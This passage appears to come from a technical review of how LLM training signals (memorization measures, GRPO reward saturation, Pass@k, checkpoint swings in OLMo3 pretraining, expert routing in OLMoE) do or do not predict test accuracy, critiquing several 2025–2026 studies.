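Doubling the number of epochs did little harm by itself. With a constant learning rate of 1×10⁻⁴, however, scores peaked early and then fell, even on mathematics. Between epochs 4 and 16, the AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7% to 37.0% and the LiveCodeBench score from 51.3% to 30.9%. No run combined the higher rate with decay, so it is unclear whether the higher rate alone would have been harmful.

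Overfitting may not explain all of this decline. Scores in the last run swung widely between checkpoints. GPQA accuracy was 42.3% after epoch 12, when the average response had 23,700 tokens, and 57.2% after epoch 14, when it had 10,100. Steadily accumulating memorization would not produce such a recovery, but large updates that repeatedly disrupted and restored the model's tendency to finish its answers would. LiveCodeBench fits this explanation less well, since its score stayed at 34.8% after epoch 14 even though its responses had returned to a normal length. The run probably suffered from both instability and a more lasting loss of accuracy.

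### How far this conflicts with the pre-memorization claim

Kang and colleagues' claim can hold even if memorization does not lower test accuracy. Once a model has memorized all its training solutions and keeps answering correctly, its accuracy before memorization stays fixed, so their measure predicts that test accuracy will not change. In Ruan and colleagues' run, GSM8K accuracy changed by less than a point between epochs 3 and 10, which is what the measure would predict if the model had memorized most of its training solutions by epoch 3.

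"Memorized" also has a weaker meaning for long traces. At a perplexity of 1.01, the chance that a random sample reproduces the trace word for word is about 37% for 100 tokens but less than one in 10²¹ for 5,000. A model writing a long solution will almost certainly diverge from the trace at some point and have to continue reasoning from there. Training on long traces may therefore give a model more practice at solving problems than reciting a few lines of arithmetic would.

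The studies also used different kinds of tests. Kang and colleagues predicted accuracy on questions from the same source as the training set, while Kopiczko and colleagues trained on a mixture of mathematics, programming and conversation, and tested on competition problems and graduate science. The pre-memorization claim does not imply that one training score will predict performance on every kind of test, and the same training can improve results on one test while worsening them on another. Ren and colleagues reported that the mathematics training that raised Qwen3-14B's GPQA score by about 21 points also raised the share of harmful requests it fully complied with from 20.0% to 53.7%.

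Accuracy before memorization may not reflect a late fall in test accuracy, because it can decrease only if the model starts getting training questions wrong. In the run with a constant learning rate of 1×10⁻⁴, mathematics accuracy fell substantially after epoch 4. If the model still answered its training questions correctly at the end, the measure would not have reflected any of this decline. If its responses to training questions had also become too long to finish, the measure would have reflected some of it. Sampling answers to the training questions at each checkpoint would show which of these happened.

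Training accuracy is harder to use when the training solutions end in wrong answers. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 such solutions and compared it with a model trained on 400 correct ones. The first model scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, against 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4% for the second. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems and so were still worth imitating. A model that reproduces the wrong answers it trained on would have a training accuracy near zero, and the cap would bring its accuracy before memorization near zero too. Scoring it against the wrong answers instead wouldn't help, because a model seldom arrives at one particular wrong answer before it has learned the trace. Kang and colleagues finetuned only on correct solutions, so they never claimed to cover training on wrong ones. But a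 model trained on wrong solutions can do as well on new questions as one trained on correct ones, and any measure based only on final answers to the training questions would predict that it does badly.

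## Training curves in reinforcement learning and pretraining

Kang and colleagues' measure requires the model's perplexity on a worked solution that it can memorize, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) supplies no such solution. The model samples several responses to a training question, a program checks the final answers, and the update makes the correct responses more likely. The measure therefore can't be computed in RLVR, where training accuracy is the share of the model's own responses that earn a reward.

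In RLVR, the software samples responses to a question before it updates the model on that question, so the reward rate during the first pass through the training set estimates accuracy on new questions from the same source without a separate evaluation. But the first pass can end after only nine or ten steps, as it does with about 1,200 questions and 128 per step.

### When every answer is right

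Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares the responses to one question with each other. If response *i* has reward *rᵢ* (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where *r̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If seven are correct, the single wrong response gets −2.65. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero, and the question no longer contributes to learning through the reward.

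In supervised finetuning, the loss keeps pushing the model towards the target trace even after its answers are all correct. Under GRPO, learning should stop once the model scores perfectly, so one might expect training and test accuracy to level off together.

### One training question

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that they don't always do so. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained for mathematics, on a single question about the wind pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7, though the dataset gives the answer as 12.8. Before training, 57.8% of the model's responses ended in 12.7 and 6.3% in 12.8. Each training step used 128 copies of the question and eight responses to each copy.

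With one training question, training accuracy reached its ceiling before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different question, about a line crossing a circle, training accuracy also reached its ceiling before step 100, and the test average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Training on the circle question alone raised the test average from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for training on a set of 1,209 questions that included it.

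In the run on all 1,209 questions, by contrast, test scores stopped improving at around step 1,000, while training accuracy was still below its ceiling at step 2,000, after more than 200 passes through the data. Stopping each run when training accuracy levelled off would have ended the one-question runs too early and the larger run too late.

Training accuracy also did not reflect a drastic change in the model's responses. By step 1,860, the model was answering the sail question with long passages of multilingual gibberish mixed into the correct calculation. Its responses to test questions were still readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

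Learning can continue because the "saturated" training accuracy is still slightly under 100%. Wang and colleagues' loss includes an entropy term, which rewards the model for varying its choice of tokens, and this variety causes occasional mistakes. At 99.5% accuracy, about five of the 1,024 responses in a step are wrong, and as the example above shows, a lone wrong response gets a large negative advantage. Test performance improved little after step 150 without the entropy term. Adding the term raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature added another 0.8. Weight decay, which strongly affects grokking, made almost no difference.

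This result has limits. Wang and colleagues usually report the checkpoint with the best test scores, which makes late gains look somewhat larger than they are. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, nearly all their runs began to get worse before step 200. A version of Qwen that had already trained on long worked solutions got worse after about 100 steps when trained on one question, but kept improving for longer when trained on four or 16. In RLVR, test performance can keep improving after training accuracy saturates, but training accuracy does not predict whether it will.

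### Gains without informative rewards

Some Qwen models improve under RLVR even when the rewards are random, which is a serious reason not to read much into the one-question results. If a reward unrelated to the answer can raise test scores, training may mostly be drawing out abilities the model already had, and the link between the reward rate and test accuracy may be specific to that model.

Wang and colleagues changed the answer they rewarded on the sail question in some experiments, and in others removed the reward and kept only the entropy term.

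| Rewarded answer | Did training accuracy saturate? | Best MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (the dataset's answer) | Yes | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | Yes | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | Yes | 57.0% |
| A large number that the model never gives | No | 64.4% |
| None, entropy term only | No | 63.4% |

The untrained model scored 36.0%, so every run in the table produced a large improvement, including the two in which no response earned a reward. Training accuracy does not rank all the runs correctly by MATH500 score. The model that learned to answer 4 had nearly perfect training accuracy against its label, but scored 7.4 points lower on MATH500 than the model that never matched its label.

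Much of the improvement comes from format. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box in only about 60% of its MATH500 responses, and up to 40% of them ended in repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable final answer, right or wrong, MATH500 accuracy rose to 65.4% and the six-test average to 29.2%. Rewarding answers that matched the dataset's gave 72.8% and 35.0% at the checkpoint with the best average. By this comparison, format alone could account for about four fifths of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the gain in the six-test average.

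It accounts for less of what happened after saturation. These are the figures for the sail question:

| Step | MATH500 responses with a boxed answer | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% |

The model had learned the format by step 60, and accuracy still rose by 4.2 points afterwards. Accuracy rose by a similar amount when a second language model graded the responses without regard to the box. But 4.2 points is only 21 questions, or about two standard errors if the two checkpoints disagree on a fifth of the test. The 9.9-point gain from the circle question would be stronger evidence if a similar breakdown showed that the model had already learned the format by step 500.

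The content of the question also seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues reduced the sail problem to "calculate the cube root of 2048", the six-test average reached only 30.0%, barely better than with the format reward. But showing Qwen2.5-Math-7B the sail question with a solution in its prompt raised its MATH500 accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, compared with 79.2% after one-question RLVR. That fits the view that the model already had most of the ability.

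The objection is harder to answer for Llama, whose six-test average rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with one-question training and to 19.5% after ten steps with only the entropy term. The random-reward objection therefore probably accounts for most of the headline improvement in Qwen and all of the improvement in Llama's one-question run. It applies less well to Qwen's slow improvement after step 100. A random-reward run of the same length would test this.

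### Training on questions the model already solves

As models improve, more of their training questions become saturated. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme case, training Qwen3 models only on the MATH training questions, about 4,300, that the untrained model answered correctly eight times out of eight. Training accuracy therefore began near its ceiling. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

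| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Standard GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| GRPO with a higher sampling temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| GRPO with three imaginary failures per group | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| GRPO with deliberately wrong solutions | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The most effective method was to prompt the model for incorrect solutions and put two of them in each group of eight. The incorrect solutions then get negative advantages and the correct ones positive, so the model learns from the question again.

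Restoring the advantages isn't enough by itself. In the fourth row, Yang and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation as if each group contained three extra failures. Every correct response then had a positive advantage, but the model had no wrong solution to learn from. The change helped the smaller model, but the larger one scored almost three points lower than it did with standard GRPO.

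One reason standard GRPO still improved the larger model is that some of the questions probably produced mistakes during training. Eight correct answers out of eight don't prove that a model always solves a question, since a model that is right 90% of the time passes this filter 43% of the time.

The averages also obscure large changes in both directions. Under standard GRPO, Qwen3-4B rose from 19.6% to 32.0% on AIME 2024 and from 13.1% to 27.4% on AIME 2025, but fell from 38.9% to 31.3% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. A training accuracy that starts near 100% has almost no room to reflect either change.

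### Predicting the result of the next stage

Developers often finetune a model on worked solutions before applying RLVR. A single RLVR run can take days, so they want to know which finetuned checkpoint to start from. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that, in one setting with Llama3-8B, test accuracy after finetuning explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning, so the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy may not be the best one to choose.

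Extra epochs are one cause of the mismatch between accuracy after finetuning and accuracy after reinforcement learning. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving on seven mathematics tests through four epochs of finetuning, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two epochs. Short solutions are another cause, since models finetuned on the shortest examples improved faster during finetuning and then gained less from reinforcement learning.

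The study's two alternative predictors both measure whether the model still has a variety of solutions to explore. Pass@*k* is the share of questions that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If *c* of *n* sampled responses to a question are correct, an unbiased estimate for that question is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With four correct responses out of 256, the model's accuracy on the question is only 1.6%, but its Pass@64 is 69%.

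Suppose model A always solves half the questions and never solves the other half, while model B solves each question 40% of the time. A has higher accuracy, 50% against 40%. But all of A's responses to any given question earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them. B produces both right and wrong answers to nearly every question and could in principle improve on all of them. Pass@64 is 50% for A and almost 100% for B.

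Validation loss is useful for a related reason. It rises during long finetuning because the model grows more certain about wording. This certainty may do little harm to accuracy at the time, but it leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to try, and reinforcement learning then tends to narrow them further. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) attributes this further narrowing partly to how models represent text. The internal vectors for different contexts tend to point in similar directions, so rewarding a token in one context also makes it more likely in others.

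*Quagmires* compares the predictors by fitting a line to half of the finetuned models and predicting the final accuracy of the other half, repeated over 100 random splits.

| Model and what varied in finetuning | Finetuned models | R² from accuracy | R² from validation loss | R² from Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, epochs and amount of data | 16 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, epochs and amount of data | 10 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
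| Llama3-8B, choice of examples | 17 | 0.58 | not applicable | 0.92 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, choice of examples | 12 | 0.73 | not applicable | 0.98 |

Validation loss doesn't apply in the last two rows because each model trained on a different kind of example, so its loss also depends on how closely its training data resemble the validation data. (The 43% figure must come from a different selection of Llama runs, since a line fitted to all 16 in the first row should do at least about as well as 0.64.)

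Pass@64 also ranked the models better. Its rank correlation with final accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.98 in the four comparisons, against 0.69 to 0.78 for ordinary accuracy. These differences are large, but each comparison covers just 10 to 17 models. In the second row the reported errors are between 0.26 and 0.38, so Pass@64's advantage there is uncertain. The study is also of little use for Qwen3-4B, because many of its finetuned versions had about the same accuracy after reinforcement learning.

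Like Kang and colleagues' threshold, the fitted line needs calibration. A developer has to run reinforcement learning on a few finetuned models before using the line to make predictions for the others. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest Pass@64 requires at least 64 responses to every test question but no calibration runs.

### Smooth loss and unstable behaviour in pretraining

Pretraining usually goes through its text about once, so saturation from repeated examples is much less of a problem. Researchers can also forecast the final loss reasonably well from the model's size and the amount of computation.

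Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, call for a science of training that covers abilities, biases and safety-related behaviour. They argue that the field spends too much effort on patching finished models and too little on studying how training produces their behaviour. They want this science first to predict outcomes from early signals, then to correct runs that are going wrong, and eventually to design training that produces chosen properties. They discuss the opposing view that large experiments and later fixes are enough as long as models keep improving. They reply that without a predictive theory, a fix that works at one scale offers limited guidance at the next.

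They also point out that a curve fitted to earlier runs can predict well even if nobody knows why it works. Accuracy before memorization seems to be this kind of predictor, since its thresholds are tuned. It may be good enough for choosing a learning rate, but there is little reason to trust its predictions in an unfamiliar setting.

A forecast of average loss can miss large changes in behaviour. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many checkpoints of OLMo3, a family of models whose developers released their training data and intermediate checkpoints. In one test, the prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that breaks the pattern. In a shortened version with three solved problems, the next might be 68 − 60, where the correct answer is 8 but continuing the pattern gives 4.

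The model with 32 billion weights got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining. At 2.19 trillion it got 0%, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. Each interval is less than 1% of the training up to that point.

Accuracy swung similarly in other tests. In one, the prompt contains 90 harmless-looking facts about a historical figure, and the model has to identify the figure and answer further questions about them. After 2 trillion tokens, the 32-billion-weight model named the person correctly about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the further questions varied between 20% and 95% across neighbouring checkpoints. Its scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable.

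Wen and colleagues checked several explanations:

- The swings also appear in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so they don't come from counting each answer as simply right or wrong.
- A single further training step barely changed the model's behaviour, even with a high learning rate, so the checkpoints were not balanced on a knife edge.
- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

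Their explanation is that general and shallow ways of answering compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training data determine which prevails. They have some evidence for the second claim. When they continued pretraining on data selected to favour either arithmetic or pattern-copying, the model's behaviour on the number test, the only test they tried this on, settled in the intended direction.

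The 0% score at 2.19 trillion tokens doesn't show that the model had forgotten how to subtract. Each question includes misleading examples that suggest a different pattern, and the score means that the model followed that pattern every time. It might still have solved the same sums without the misleading examples. Scores also fluctuate differently from test to test. The correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43 even for two similar tests, which both ask the model to label film reviews with the meanings of "positive" and "negative" swapped. A bad result on one test is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint generalizes badly overall.

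The choice of checkpoint can still affect results after finetuning. Wen and colleagues picked a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same finetuning on mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3% on GPQA and the later one 29.8%. After general finetuning, the earlier one resisted 53% of attacks in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, compared with 21% for the later one. The earlier checkpoint also beat the final one on both tests. This is a single pair chosen for its contrast, so typical differences are probably smaller. But anyone who measures such behaviour at one checkpoint should also test neighbouring ones, because the difference between two models may be no larger than the change in one model over 20 billion tokens.

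### Tracking generalization through expert routing

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a signal inside the network that follows test accuracy more closely than the loss does. They studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion weights. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

For each training text, Li and colleagues list the most heavily used experts in each layer, adding them in order of use until they account for 70% of the routing weight. The lists for all layers form the text's pathway. Their first measure is the average number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's pathway into another's. If two texts both use experts 3, 1 and 5 in the first layer, but one uses 9 and 1 in the second while the other uses 9 and 4, the distance is one. The second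 measure is how similar a single text's routing is between consecutive layers.

They apply these measures to texts that the model has "memorized", meaning that the loss on the text has fallen to a low level and stays there. In a single pass, as they acknowledge, a text can meet this definition before the model has trained on it, so the word means something much weaker than copying. After the loss on these texts levelled off, their pathways continued to become more alike and smoother from layer to layer. The proposed explanation is that the model is finding shared ways to process related texts, which should also help with new ones.

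To measure test accuracy, they lightly finetuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it in four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

| Measure | Correlation with test accuracy, range over the four areas |
|---|---|
| Distance between pathways | −0.98 to −0.93 |
| Smoothness across layers | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.07 to 0.79 |
| Validation loss | −0.58 to 0.55 |

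Both routing measures need only training texts and cost almost nothing to compute. (The printed formula for the second gives lower values to smoother pathways, so the correlations presumably use the opposite sign.)

The correlations are much less impressive than they look, because they are based on very few checkpoints. Li and colleagues sampled ten and used only those after test accuracy had begun its steady rise. The reported rank correlations suggest that four remained for mathematics and five for common sense. With four checkpoints, two of them tied in accuracy, a rank correlation has to be a multiple of about 0.105 and can't exceed 0.949. All five values for mathematics fit this pattern, and the values for both routing measures are exactly 0.949.

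When accuracy rises steadily over four or five checkpoints, anything else that changes steadily will correlate with it almost perfectly. The number of training steps would too, and it is the natural baseline. A more convincing test would be whether the routing measures can distinguish two models at the same stage of training, or detect a checkpoint that is worse than the one before.

Li and colleagues' evidence for delayed generalization has a related weakness. They grouped test questions by the point in training after which the model always answered them correctly, then plotted accuracy for each group. This selection guarantees that each group's accuracy reaches 100% at the chosen point. The delay between the falling loss and the rising accuracy is more informative, but it depends on how they matched groups of training texts to groups of test questions.

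The routing results also cannot show whether the swings Wen and colleagues found have a visible internal cause. OLMo3-32B has no experts to route between, and ten checkpoints spread over a whole pretraining run would easily miss a collapse lasting 20 billion tokens. Computing the routing measures at closely spaced OLMoE checkpoints, alongside tests like the one with the misleading sums, would show whether the measures change when the model's behaviour does.
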